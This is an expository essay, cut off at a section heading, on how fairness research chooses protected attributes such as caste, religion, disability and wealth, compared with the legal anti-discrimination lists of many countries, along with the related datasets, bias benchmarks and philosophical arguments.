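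Australia has separate federal acts on race, sex, disability and age. The Sex Discrimination Act also covers sexual orientation, gender identity and intersex status. No federal act bans religious discrimination generally, for example by shops and landlords. A bill that would have done so passed the lower house in 2022 but lapsed before that year's election. The Fair Work Act does cover religious discrimination at work, along with discrimination based on political opinion and social origin.

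Even this list depends on where someone works. The Fair Work Act exempts conduct that is "not unlawful" under the discrimination law of the place where it happens. In 2019 a federal judge concluded that a lawyer in Sydney could not rely on the ground of political opinion, because the law of New South Wales did not cover it. State and territory lists can also be longer than the federal ones. Victoria protects physical features, including height and weight, which would have helped Karsten Kaltoft, the Danish childminder. The Australian Capital Territory protects employment status, which includes being unemployed or working part-time. Using a model that marks down applicants without a current job could therefore cause legal trouble in Canberra, but not in most of the world.

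### Where the state penalises a group that others protect

These countries differ most on sexual orientation. South Africa, Mexico, Israel and Australia name it in laws that bind employers. In some other countries, courts have extended existing law to cover it. India's Supreme Court held in 2018 that the constitutional ground of sex includes sexual orientation, and struck down the colonial-era ban on gay sex. Brazil's top court decided in 2019 that the racism law covers homophobia and transphobia until Congress passes a specific law.

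Singapore repealed its ban on sex between men in 2022. But its Workplace Fairness Act states that "sex" does not include sexual orientation or gender identity, so courts there cannot interpret the word to include them, as India's courts did.

In South Korea, the human rights commission can investigate an employer who dismisses a man for being gay, but the military criminal code punishes sex between men in the armed forces with up to two years in prison. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that this provision does not apply to consensual sex in private while off duty.

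Senegal punishes same-sex acts with prison and does not name sexual orientation among its protected grounds. Kenya's penal code allows up to 14 years in prison for gay sex, and the High Court upheld that law in 2019. But in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that officials had wrongly refused to register a gay rights organisation, because the constitution's ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation. A gay Kenyan can therefore cite the constitution against an employer who rejects him, but doing so may give the police evidence of a crime.

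## Which attributes fairness research has studied

Laws protect dozens of characteristics, from caste in India to dress in Kenya, but researchers can compare only groups they can identify in the data. Most fairness studies use public tables in which each row describes a person and each column an attribute. The most popular table, Adult, comes from 1994 US census data, and researchers use it to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It has columns for race, sex, age and marital status, but none for religion or disability.

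### Attributes in the standard datasets

Simson and colleagues, whose 2024 study includes a table of legal lists of protected grounds, also checked which of those grounds researchers could study and which they did. They examined 36 tabular datasets and 280 experiments from 142 papers, the latest from June 2021. They sorted the legal grounds into seven families: gender and sexual identity; racial and ethnic origin; socio-economic status; religion, belief and opinion; family; disability and health; and age.

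None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded disability or health, but no experiment compared groups on that basis. Socio-economic attributes were more common in the data, but researchers seldom treated them as protected. The figures on how attributes were used come from the 233 experiments for which Simson and colleagues could determine, or at least guess, the protected attributes.

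These gaps do not match the law, since slightly more countries ban workplace discrimination based on religion or disability than on race.

Three datasets account for 64% of the 280 experiments. Adult appeared in 84, COMPAS in 69 and German Credit, a table of 1,000 loan applicants, in 26. An attribute that none of the three includes is therefore absent from most of the experiments. When Simson and colleagues looked at papers from two conferences in 2023, they found isolated experiments on sexual orientation, property and disability, but still none on religion.

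### Why religion, disability and wealth are missing

Data protection law is one possible reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of special category data, including religion and health, unless an exception applies. American law restricts what employers may ask about disability. People also withhold information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mentions job applicants who leave out their gender because they fear discrimination in a field dominated by the other sex.

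But the GDPR puts racial and ethnic origin in the same special category as religion, and race is among the most studied attributes. Most of the popular datasets also come from the United States, where the GDPR generally does not apply. Simson and colleagues conclude that data protection explains only part of the pattern.

Reliance on old public datasets explains the absence of religion better. The US census does not ask about religion, and the American law that makes mortgage lenders report applicants' race and sex does not make them report religion, so researchers who reuse these records have no data on it. Simson and colleagues argue that tests by ethnicity are not an adequate substitute, although ethnicity and religion often overlap, because an applicant can face discrimination on both grounds at once and because US statistics have traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern and North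 African origin as white. A test by race would therefore place many American Muslims in the advantaged group.

Missing data is a weaker excuse for not studying disability than it used to be. Folktables, a collection of recent US census survey data, was released in 2021 and intended to replace Adult. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that its columns include whether a person has difficulty remembering, concentrating or making decisions. Folktables was already the second most popular dataset in the 2023 sample, yet almost nobody in that sample studied disability. Simson and colleagues suggest that researchers also avoid the subject because disabilities vary so much that a single yes-or-no column would misrepresent them. But that variation is a better reason to use several columns than to leave disability out.

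Wealth is different because the data often exist. In the Adult dataset, income is the outcome that the model predicts, so it would make little sense to group people by income as well. In lending, income is an ordinary input. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes socio-economic status among the characteristics on which a fair system should not discriminate, but treats annual income as a legitimate input for loan decisions. A bank needs to know whether a borrower can repay, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a model that ranks CVs, because an applicant's family income is irrelevant to most jobs.

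Simson and colleagues add that many people think of wealth and poverty as deserved, which may discourage researchers from measuring gaps between rich and poor. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) is one exception. It tests a method on records of Portuguese secondary school students and treats parental education, which is close to the legal ground of social origin, as a protected attribute.

### Datasets and papers in 2025 and 2026

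Researchers now have more datasets to choose from, but these do not cover many more protected grounds. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets prepared for fairness research. Ten of them are versions of Folktables and four are versions of German Credit, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, and none comes specifically from Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

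For 32 of these datasets, all openly licensed, FairGround suggests which attributes researchers should test. For 27 of them, it suggests only race or ethnicity, sex, or age. Two of the others add marital status, one uses whether a loan applicant is a foreign worker, one uses a family's finances and the parents' situation, and one is an artificial dataset. An algorithm chose these combinations because fairness methods performed differently on them, so the list does not show which attributes its compilers think most important.

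Including more countries changes this only a little. FairGround has a separate selection in which no two datasets come from the same country. Its Taiwanese, Turkish and Portuguese datasets each provide a comparison by sex, and its German dataset provides one by age. The Dutch dataset adds citizenship.

Researchers also still use the old datasets. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies and found that Adult and German Credit were used most often. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares ways to reduce bias on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, using sex, race and age, which it calls the three most commonly studied attributes. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, tests a new fairness measure on data that includes Adult and COMPAS, with race reduced to white and non-white in Adult and to African-American and other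 in COMPAS.

It is reasonable to test a new method on the data that everyone else used, because that makes it easiest to compare with earlier methods. But a method that narrows the gap between two racial groups in the Adult dataset may not do the same for a dozen religious groups of very different sizes.

Researchers can also misunderstand what a familiar dataset contains. German Credit has a column that combines sex with marital status, so single men share a code with women who are or have been married. The statistician Ulrike Grömping pointed out in 2019 that nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 papers using the dataset had reported doing so, and *APFEx* (2025), which proposes a method for intersectional groups, still lists sex among its attributes.

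Surveys of conference papers give somewhat different results, because they include research on text and images. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias published over ten years at four major venues. Some papers covered several attributes, so the shares of papers covering each attribute add up to more than 100%.

| Attribute | Share of the 189 papers |
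|---|---|
| Gender | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 30.2% |
| Age | 20.6% |
| Religion | 19.1% |
| Nationality | 13.2% |

Gender is by far the most studied attribute, and about a fifth of the papers are about one topic, the association of gender with occupations. Research on race also tends to be narrow. Wang (2025) observes in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that fairness research generally treats race as Black and white and gender as men and women.

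Race is a prominent topic in fairness research but a rare one in machine learning as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 254 that focused on race, fewer than four in a thousand. More than half of these appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers. The classification used titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that tests for racial gaps only in its experiments.

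Religion, absent from the tabular datasets, appears in almost a fifth of the papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, probably because researchers testing a language model can write a religion into the prompt without needing data about real people. Social scientists have long tested employers similarly by sending them pairs of fictional applications that differ in one detail. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that such experiments have found discrimination against women and non-white applicants and point to a risk for older and disabled applicants. Researchers can use this method to study a protected characteristic even when data protection law restricts collecting data on it or existing datasets omit it.

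### From an American agency's list to tests in Asia

Researchers still have to decide which identities to write into the prompts. The categories in two influential American tests come largely from the EEOC's list of protected grounds. Nangia and colleagues published the first, *CrowS-Pairs*, in 2020. It contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, and in each pair one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. A model counts as biased if it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence in well over half of the pairs.

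In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published *BBQ*, which contains more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model must choose which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal this, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Another version does reveal the answer, and the researchers check whether the model is less accurate when that answer contradicts the stereotype. The question-answering model UnifiedQA was up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate overall when the correct answer fitted the stereotype, and more than 5 points more accurate on questions about gender.

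Both tests cover age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socio-economic status. This list differs slightly from the agency's. Federal employment law covers genetic information, which neither test includes, but does not name physical appearance or socio-economic status.

Researchers in Asia then adapted these tests to their own countries. *KoBBQ* (Jin and colleagues, 2024) is Korean, *CBBQ* (Huang and Xiong, 2024) is Chinese and *JBBQ* (Yanaka and colleagues, 2024) is Japanese. *IndiBias* (Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) builds on CrowS-Pairs to cover India.

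| Category | BBQ (US) | KoBBQ (South Korea) | CBBQ (China) | JBBQ (Japan) | IndiBias (India) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical appearance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Race, ethnicity or nationality | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
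| Socio-economic status | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Occupation |
| Region within the country | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Education | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Family structure | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Political orientation | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Household registration | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Disease | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Caste | – | – | – | – | Yes |

The Korean additions all match protected grounds in Korean law. Most of the Chinese additions also have some legal protection, but education does not, because Chinese employers may legitimately select people by it.

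The Japanese test only removes categories. It has no category for family origin, so a model could be biased against the Buraku people and still score well. The Indian test adds caste and region but drops disability and sexual orientation, although Indian law gives both some protection.

Stereotypes differ from group to group, so adding a category's name to an existing test is not enough. Wang criticises a well-known set of tests for applying each of its 16 stereotypes to every group on its list. One is that women should not work in science and engineering, which few prejudiced Americans would recognise as a stereotype if it were applied to Asians. Inserting caste names into American questions would have the same problem, so researchers need people who know the local prejudices.

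Even tests that cover many attributes can divide people into American groups. *GenFair* (2025) generates prompts that vary religion, language, political views, marital status, social status and economic conditions, among other things. This range is much closer to the international legal lists than that of most work on tabular data. But its five ethnic groups are Caucasian, African-American, Asian, Hispanic and Native American, so a researcher could not use them to look for prejudice against people from Bihar or Henan.

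### Caste, religion and region in language models

In 2025 Dhiraj Singha, an Indian sociologist, asked ChatGPT to improve the English in an application for a fellowship. The chatbot also changed his surname to Sharma, a name associated with privileged castes, whereas Singha can indicate that someone is a Dalit. The journalist Nilesh Christopher reported this in *MIT Technology Review*, along with a test of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. The model had to fill a gap in each of 105 sentences, such as one about a man who cleans sewers, with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin", the highest-ranking group. It chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them, or 76%. The older GPT-4o had refused to answer 42% of the prompts, while GPT-5 hardly ever refused.

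The sentences came from *Indian-BhED*, a dataset by Khandelwal and colleagues, who had used it to test three earlier models, GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-3.5. The models preferred the stereotype in 63–79% of the sentences about caste and 69–72% of those about religion. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The models tended to show less bias on gender and race, the attributes that Western researchers usually test. This could be because developers mainly correct the biases they measure, but the training data could also explain it.

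Forced choices exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a model that must choose between two castes cannot answer that the sentence doesn't say. Seth and colleagues (2025) avoided this by asking GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other major events in Indian families. They then compared the characters' religions and castes with census figures. The model gave dominant groups a larger share of the stories than they have of the population, even when the prompts encouraged diversity.

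*FairI Tales* (2025) covers the broadest range of Indian identities, with 12 religions, 24 castes, 30 regional identities and a number of tribes. It tested 14 language models on scenarios written from stereotypes collected about each group, and found strong bias against marginalised groups. Because the study treats region as a separate identity, a private company in India that runs such a test may find a regional bias that it has no clear legal duty to remove.

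In the best-known result on religion, from 2021, Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3, an older model, the opening words of a sentence about two Muslims walking into a building or room, and 66 of 100 completions involved violence. The rate was far lower for other religious groups. But as Simson and colleagues point out, fairness research has studied the text models generate about Muslims, not whether models deny Muslims jobs or loans. The results on caste have the same limitation. A model that associates Dalits with sewers might also rank their CVs lower, but researchers would have to test it with CVs to find out.

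### Legal grounds that hardly anyone tests

Many protected grounds appear in neither the standard datasets nor these language-model tests. None of the five tests in the table has a category for pregnancy, genetic characteristics, trade union activity, past convictions or caregiving, and none of the attributes that FairGround suggests for its 32 openly licensed datasets matches these grounds.

Suppose an employer uses one model to rank CVs in New York City, France, India and South Africa. Ready-made tests would help the employer check for bias by sex, race and age, but would help much less with caregiving in New York, place of residence or surname in France, or HIV status in South Africa. For caste in India, the employer could adapt the groups and stereotypes from *FairI Tales*, but would have to write the CVs itself.

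Language is a partial exception. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested models that predict the outcome of court cases, and compared their accuracy for Swiss judgments in German, French and Italian. About 50,000 of these judgments were in German but only 4,000 in Italian, so the models had far less Italian text to learn from. A hiring model in South Africa could have the same problem with applicants who write in isiZulu. *FairLex* also compared regions within Switzerland and within China, and European court applicants by age and gender.

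Researchers also study attributes that the main legal lists do not name. Simson and colleagues found a few experiments on body-mass index, alcohol consumption, neighbourhood, profession and employment status. However, they drew their list of legal grounds from international documents and from American and EU law, and some jurisdictions do protect some of these attributes. For example, Michigan protects weight, and the Australian Capital Territory protects employment status.

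Other choices have less to do with law. *APFEx* uses hair colour as a sensitive attribute in a dataset of face photographs, apparently because the dataset includes labels for it. Some comparisons in *FairLex* are between areas of law, or between people and organisations as parties to a case, rather than between groups that share a personal characteristic. These comparisons can show whether a method works for groups of different sizes, but they are informative about discrimination only if the groups overlap with protected ones.

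## Arguments for and against following the law

People disagree about how researchers should choose the attributes they test for bias, though hardly anyone defends testing for an attribute such as hair colour just because the dataset has a column for it. Some want researchers to copy the attributes from a legal list. Others would start with the list and add whatever matters locally. Wachter argues that the usual reasons for protecting a characteristic do not fit many of the groups that algorithms create. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) argue that asking for a fair algorithm means almost nothing until somebody has made social choices, starting with which groups to protect. They work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, where they have to build such systems.

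### Copying the legal list

An engineer who checks a hiring model may know little about the history of discrimination in the country where the employer will use it. That country's legal list of protected characteristics reflects some of this history. South Africa's list includes HIV status, China's includes rural workers and Ireland's includes Travellers because people in these groups suffered discrimination long before legislators acted, and an engineer in California would be unlikely to think of all three.

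The lists also have an authority that the engineer's choice lacks. Campaigners and employers argued over them in public, parliaments voted for them, and courts have applied them in disputes. If a company and its critics disagree about whether caste matters, the engineer has no mandate to settle the question.

A fixed list also makes it harder for companies to hide bad results. A company could test its model on twelve attributes, find large gaps on four of them and publish only the other eight results, all of them accurate. Regoli and colleagues warn of *fairwashing*, in which a company picks convenient methods to give the false impression that its system is ethical. If the law has already named the attributes, outsiders can see which ones the company left out.

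Finally, courts and regulators can use results about legally protected attributes. Wang points out that testing whether a model is legally discriminatory is manageable because a researcher needs to examine only a limited number of protected attributes.

Critics can ask in reply which country's law researchers should follow. Much of the field has followed American law. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) notes that technical papers nearly always compare groups by categories such as race, ethnic origin, sex and religion, and took the term "protected groups" from the US Civil Rights Act. Some papers take their idea of fairness from American court cases such as *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which concerned a company that required high school diplomas for jobs that did not need them.

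Two of the arguments for following the law also conflict. Suppose the employer that ranks CVs in New York City, France, India and South Africa uses the local list in each place. Each result would be useful to a local court, but nobody could fully compare the four, because the South African test would include HIV status and the French one would include surname. One common list would make the results comparable but would match none of the four laws exactly. Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*, describe a similar tension between standardisation and localisation in AI regulation. They think a standard procedure for choosing a definition of fairness could make audits cheaper, but they want people who know the context to be able to refine it.

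In India, an engineer who strictly followed the law would test a private company's model only for grounds on which the law clearly bars the company from discriminating. That would leave out religion, which is a strange result. A defender of legal lists could answer that the engineer should use the constitution's list instead, even though most of it does not apply to private employers. But the engineer would then be choosing a list for its contents rather than simply following the law.

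Even researchers who set out to copy legal lists have to decide what to include. Simson and colleagues made two reasonable omissions from their table that were not based on the law. They left out veteran status, although some countries protect it, and a Californian rule against penalising people for using their privacy rights, because it applies in only one country.

### Adding what matters locally

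A more flexible approach treats the legal list as a minimum. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) describes two studies that compared groups the law rarely protects, in each case because of a specific way the software might fail. In one, researchers had used data mostly from city students to develop software that detects students' emotions. They expected rural schools to adopt it, so they checked whether it was fair to both urban and rural students. In the other, researchers compared fast and slow learners using a system that lets students work at their own pace.

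Sambasivan and colleagues made the best-known case for local attributes in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), based on 36 interviews with researchers and activists who work with marginalised communities in India. They want fairness research there to cover attributes such as caste, religion and class. They also argue that even a complete list of attributes would not be enough, because the data may be misleading. For example, many Indian women share a phone with relatives, so a model that treats the phone's history as one person's behaviour will misjudge them.

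In health care, some local attributes describe countries rather than people. In *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), Asiedu and colleagues asked members of the public and experts about medical AI in Africa. Participants thought that colonial history, country of origin and national income could make an AI system biased. Discrimination laws do not list colonial history or national income, since no employer or doctor rejects a person because of her country's average income. But a diagnostic model trained on patients in rich countries may work badly in poor ones, where hospitals have older scanners and people have different diseases.

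Many legal lists already include sexual orientation and gender identity, but research has fallen behind the law on both. Tomasev and colleagues argue in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) that most fairness methods assume the attribute has been recorded, whereas sexual orientation and gender identity are often missing, unknown or impossible to measure. They want queer people to take part in deciding what researchers study and how. Singapore's new workplace law excludes both characteristics, so a researcher there who copied the legal list would leave them out and never address how to measure them.

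The obvious objection to local additions is that someone can always propose another attribute, and a company that chooses its own can avoid those that would embarrass it. Wang replies that the number of possible groups is a serious problem only in the abstract, because the purpose of a real study narrows the choice. For example, one attribute may be enough to show that a supposedly objective model is unfair. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* adds that researchers should specify the groups in advance. This stops a company from hiding results after it has seen them, though the company can still leave out an attribute on which it expects to do badly.

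It is also unclear who should decide what matters locally. In the African study, experts generally agreed that colonial history was relevant to AI, but most members of the public saw no direct link between the two. A researcher's list of attributes would therefore have depended on which group they consulted. Research teams, unlike legislatures, have no established way to settle such disagreements.

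### Wachter's argument about algorithmic groups

Some of the groups that models create would not occur to legislators or local experts. Wachter gives examples from insurance, lending and hiring. Dutch insurers have charged higher rates for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. Lenders can judge applicants by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters in a form. Job applicants have done better when they applied through Chrome rather than the browser that came with their computer.

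Some of these algorithmic groups, as Wachter calls them, are easy to understand, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others, such as people whose photographs share certain pixels, mean nothing to a human observer. If an algorithmic group overlaps enough with a protected one, a claimant can argue that the model has used a proxy. Wachter is concerned with groups that have no such overlap. She argues that discrimination law does not protect them, for four reasons:

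1. Courts with closed lists will not add them. The EU's Court of Justice refused to add obesity, so it is unlikely to add dog ownership.
2. They lack the usual features of a protected ground, such as immutability or a history of oppression. A group may also exist only until the model changes, and membership does not follow someone from the job market to the housing market as her sex does.
3. Many theories say that discrimination is wrong because the discriminator treats some people as inferior. An algorithm has no such attitude to dog owners.
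4. Discrimination law usually compares one group with another that does better. If the groups keep changing, it is hard to say who the better-treated group is.

Philosophers have three main explanations of why discrimination is wrong, which appeal to harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) finds that all three work less well for algorithmic discrimination than for standard cases.

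Wachter nevertheless thinks algorithmic groups deserve protection, because their members suffer the same harm as victims of ordinary discrimination. They lose jobs, loans and homes because of something they cannot control, and they cannot plan their lives around criteria they do not understand. In her view, the criteria for important decisions should be stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and should have a proven or at least intuitive connection to the decision. Students know that universities look at school grades and can try to improve them, even though grades may reflect social bias. They cannot do the same with their scrolling speed if they do not know it matters.

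Wachter calls this loss of control *artificial immutability*. A person might be able to change the characteristic in principle, but the way the algorithm uses it makes it as fixed in practice as her age. This can happen for five reasons:

- Opacity: people do not know which group the model has put them in, or what defines the group.
- Vagueness: a bank may say that it considers online behaviour without explaining what good online behaviour is.
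- Instability: the criteria change as the model learns from new data, so last year's successful application is no guide to this year's.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the model may use eye movements or heartbeats, which people can hardly control and may not know it is recording.
- Lack of a social concept: people have no word for the group, so they cannot work out how to join or leave it.

Telling people more about the model would solve only part of the problem, because an applicant who learns that software is tracking her eyes still cannot choose how they move. Wachter therefore wants the law to treat artificially immutable characteristics much like traditional ones. She also supports a "right to reasonable inferences", which she developed with Brent Mittelstadt. Before using a model for important decisions, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for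 the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

The right to reasonable inferences looks workable in outline, because people can use it without identifying a disadvantaged group. An employer whose model ranks Chrome users higher would have to explain why the browser matters. The employer might answer that Chrome users tend to stay in the job longer, and someone would then have to decide whether that correlation is a good enough reason. Wachter leaves open when a company may use an artificially immutable characteristic, which is the hardest part of the question.

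Extending discrimination law would be more difficult. Opacity, vagueness and instability are faults in how an organisation makes decisions, not characteristics of the people it rejects. Owning a dog could be artificially immutable while an employer kept its criteria secret, but not after it published them. It is hard to see how a legislature could add such a characteristic to a list of protected ones.

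The theory may also be too broad. A human interviewer who decides that someone "wouldn't fit in" is being opaque and vague too, and may apply a different standard next week. One possible answer is that algorithms operate on a larger scale. Wachter cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that isolated arbitrary decisions are usually not a moral concern, but that systematic exclusion needs a justification. An applicant whom one interviewer dislikes can apply elsewhere, but if a hundred employers buy the same model, they may all reject her for the same reason.

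Wachter's theory is of limited use to fairness researchers choosing attributes, because they can't plan a study around a group that exists only inside the model. Some methods do search a model's results for badly treated groups without naming them first. The theory is more helpful for examining a model's inputs. A researcher can ask why an employer uses someone's browser, scrolling speed or eye movements at all.

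### Objections to long lists

Long lists of protected characteristics include some that sometimes justify different treatment. A travel insurer may charge a 75-year-old more than a 30-year-old because older travellers are more likely to need expensive medical care, and no EU directive forbids this. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums, even though young men cause more car accidents than young women. One argument for treating age differently from sex is that most people are young and then old, so they pay more at one age and less at another, while a man who pays more for being male may do so all his life.

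Wealth causes a similar problem in lending. Regoli and colleagues quote the European Commission's 2021 proposal for a consumer credit directive, which would have banned discrimination on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Property is one of those grounds, so the proposal, read literally, would have stopped banks from preferring borrowers with savings. The directive that the EU adopted in 2023 allows lenders to offer different terms if objective criteria justify them.

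Such cases affect how researchers should compare people, but they are not a good reason to leave out the attribute. A bank has good reason to lend less often to people with little money, but it may also turn away poor people who would have repaid. To find out whether it does, a researcher must record applicants' wealth and compare rich and poor applicants who were equally able to repay.

Another objection is that some grounds hardly vary in the data. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, six of them have a pardoned conviction, and the model selects 10% of all applicants. A model that ignored convictions would reject all six about 53% of the time (0.9^6), so the employer would learn almost nothing from testing for bias against them.

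The researcher should report that the data cannot be used to tell whether there was bias, not that there was none. The low number of applicants with convictions may itself result from discrimination, since people with convictions may not apply to a company that never hires them. Fictional CVs can help because the researcher can create as many applicants with a pardoned conviction as the test needs.

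The most serious objection is that measuring a persecuted group can put its members in danger. Rwandan identity cards recorded whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi, and during the genocide of 1994, militias at roadblocks used them to decide whom to kill. An employer's records are less visible than an identity card, but hackers can steal them and governments can demand them. In Kenya, where gay sex is a crime, an employer that asked applicants about their sexual orientation only to check for bias would still create a list that the police could use.

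Regoli and colleagues describe the same dilemma for a team that has built a model to rank job applicants and has taken care to avoid bias by gender and nationality. The manager points out that the team cannot rule out bias by religion or political opinion, because it has no data on either. Regoli and colleagues leave open whether the team should ask applicants about their beliefs solely to run the test, but cite Buyl and De Bie (2024), who think that collecting such data may be morally unacceptable and that most people would not want to give it.

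The danger comes from collecting information about real people, so some tests avoid it. The Kenyan employer could give its model pairs of fictional CVs, one of which mentions volunteering for a gay rights organisation. If the model ranks that CV lower, the employer has found a problem without asking anyone about their private life or putting any applicant at risk. The test would miss bias that works through subtler clues.

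### When a government changes the list

Legal lists of protected characteristics change with politics, so a study that copies them will change too. A researcher who tested an Iowa landlord's screening software against state law in June 2025, just before the state stopped protecting gender identity, would have included that attribute. If she had repeated the test in August, she would have left it out, even though the software and the tenants were the same. If landlords had responded to the new law by treating transgender tenants worse, she would not have detected it in the second test.

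If researchers should follow the law because elected legislators made it, they should also accept later changes to its list of protected characteristics. That is reasonable when a study checks whether a landlord is complying with the law, but makes less sense when the researcher uses the list as a record of known injustice. Legislators usually add a characteristic because somebody has shown that there is a problem, but they can remove one without evidence that the problem has gone.

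Some grounds do become less important. Wachter discusses the legal scholar Iyiola Solanke, who bases protection on stigma and accepts that stigma can fade, as it has for divorced people in many countries. But a researcher can test whether that has happened, for example by keeping the attribute in the study and seeing whether the gap disappears.

International lists are more stable but can be incomplete. The Universal Declaration's list has not changed since 1948 and does not name disability, age or sexual orientation. To compare results over several years, a researcher could instead use the same attributes throughout and state which ones the law protected each year.

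### What would justify an unlisted attribute?

Philosophers defining discrimination face a similar choice about which characteristics to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Discrimination* begins with the broadest view, that people can discriminate on the basis of anything, such as whether someone was born in a pink hospital. This view would give researchers an endless list of attributes. It also seems too broad, since an employer who picks applicants by tossing a coin acts arbitrarily but doesn't discriminate.

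A narrower view is that the characteristic must be *socially salient*, meaning it affects how people treat one another in many areas of life. Race and sex are salient, unlike eye colour, because they have influenced where people work and study and how the police treat them. On this view, people can also discriminate against members of an advantaged group, such as men, so a researcher who adds an attribute should compare all the groups it defines.

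A rival view is that only characteristics that mark disadvantaged groups deserve protection. This explains why discrimination against poor people seems worse than discrimination against rich people. It does not easily explain why most people accept that universities may select students by ability, even though people of low intelligence are often poor.

*Grounding Unlawful Discrimination* (Foran, 2022) avoids this problem by combining salience with moral irrelevance. Foran argues that the law should protect a characteristic if it is generally irrelevant to how people deserve to be treated and prejudices that deny people's equal worth are widespread enough to make it salient. Supporting a football team would not normally qualify, but Foran mentions Glasgow as an exception. The city's two big clubs, Celtic and Rangers, have traditionally had Catholic and Protestant supporters respectively, so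 a person's team can attract real hostility. A researcher might therefore have a good reason to test whether a hiring model penalises people for mentioning their club in Glasgow, but not in Madrid.

Foran also suggests testing whether a characteristic is irrelevant in the right sense by imagining an employer with a practical reason to consider it. An employer might save money by rejecting women who could take maternity leave, but most people would still call that wrong, so sex is irrelevant in this sense. Strength is relevant, because a fire service acts properly when it rejects people who are too weak to do the work.

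Researchers need evidence that a label is salient, and Solanke offers ten questions that can help them look for it. These include whether the label has a long history, whether people use it to stereotype others, and whether those it describes lose access to important resources. Caste in India would meet all three conditions, while dog ownership would probably meet none.

However, salience can't be the only reason to protect people. People with a genetic risk of disease have not traditionally been stigmatized, and many do not know about their risk, but American law still bars employers from using genetic information against them. The scale of an algorithm's use can also matter, such as when a hundred employers buy the same model.

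These arguments suggest four questions about any attribute that the law does not list:

1. Do people suffer because of it in several areas of life, or could one widely used system shut the same people out of many opportunities?
2. Would it be wrong to reject a suitable person because of it, even if it helps to predict suitability on average?
3. Could this system plausibly treat people differently because of it, directly or through a proxy?
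4. Can the researcher test for it without putting people in serious danger?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the researcher should add the attribute. If the law lists the attribute for this kind of decision, or did until recently, she can skip the first two questions and should leave the attribute out only if the answer to the third or fourth is no. If she leaves it out, she should report why. In either case, she should answer the questions before she sees any results.

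The table applies the test to the employer that ranks CVs in four places.

| Attribute | Does the law list it for this employer? | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, Mumbai | Not clearly | Add | Prejudice affects many areas of life, and names often reveal religion |
| Family wealth, New York City | No | Add | It is irrelevant to most jobs, but schools and unpaid internships can reveal it |
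| Physical appearance, France | Yes | Keep if the model sees photographs | A model that reads only text has little information about appearance |
| HIV status, South Africa | Yes | Keep, using fictional CVs | Asking real applicants could expose them |
| Choice of browser, all four places | No | Add if many employers use the same model | One employer's odd preference does limited harm |
| Years of relevant experience, all four places | No | Leave out | Employers may usually prefer experienced applicants |

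Some of these decisions are open to argument. Few CVs mention HIV, so one researcher might leave the ground out because the model can't infer an applicant's status. Another might reply that applicants sometimes list voluntary work with an HIV charity or have long employment gaps because of illness. Since South African law names HIV status, the first researcher would have to show that such clues don't affect the model's output, which is easiest to do by running the test.

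## Finding the law that applies to a system

To find the list of protected grounds that applies to a system, a researcher has to establish four things:

1. Where are the people whom the system affects?
2. Which sector does it serve, such as employment, housing or credit?
3. Is its user a public body or a private one?
4. Does the law reach the system's effects, or only the way it treats people?

A mistake about any of these can add grounds that do not apply or leave out some that do.

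### Place, sector and user

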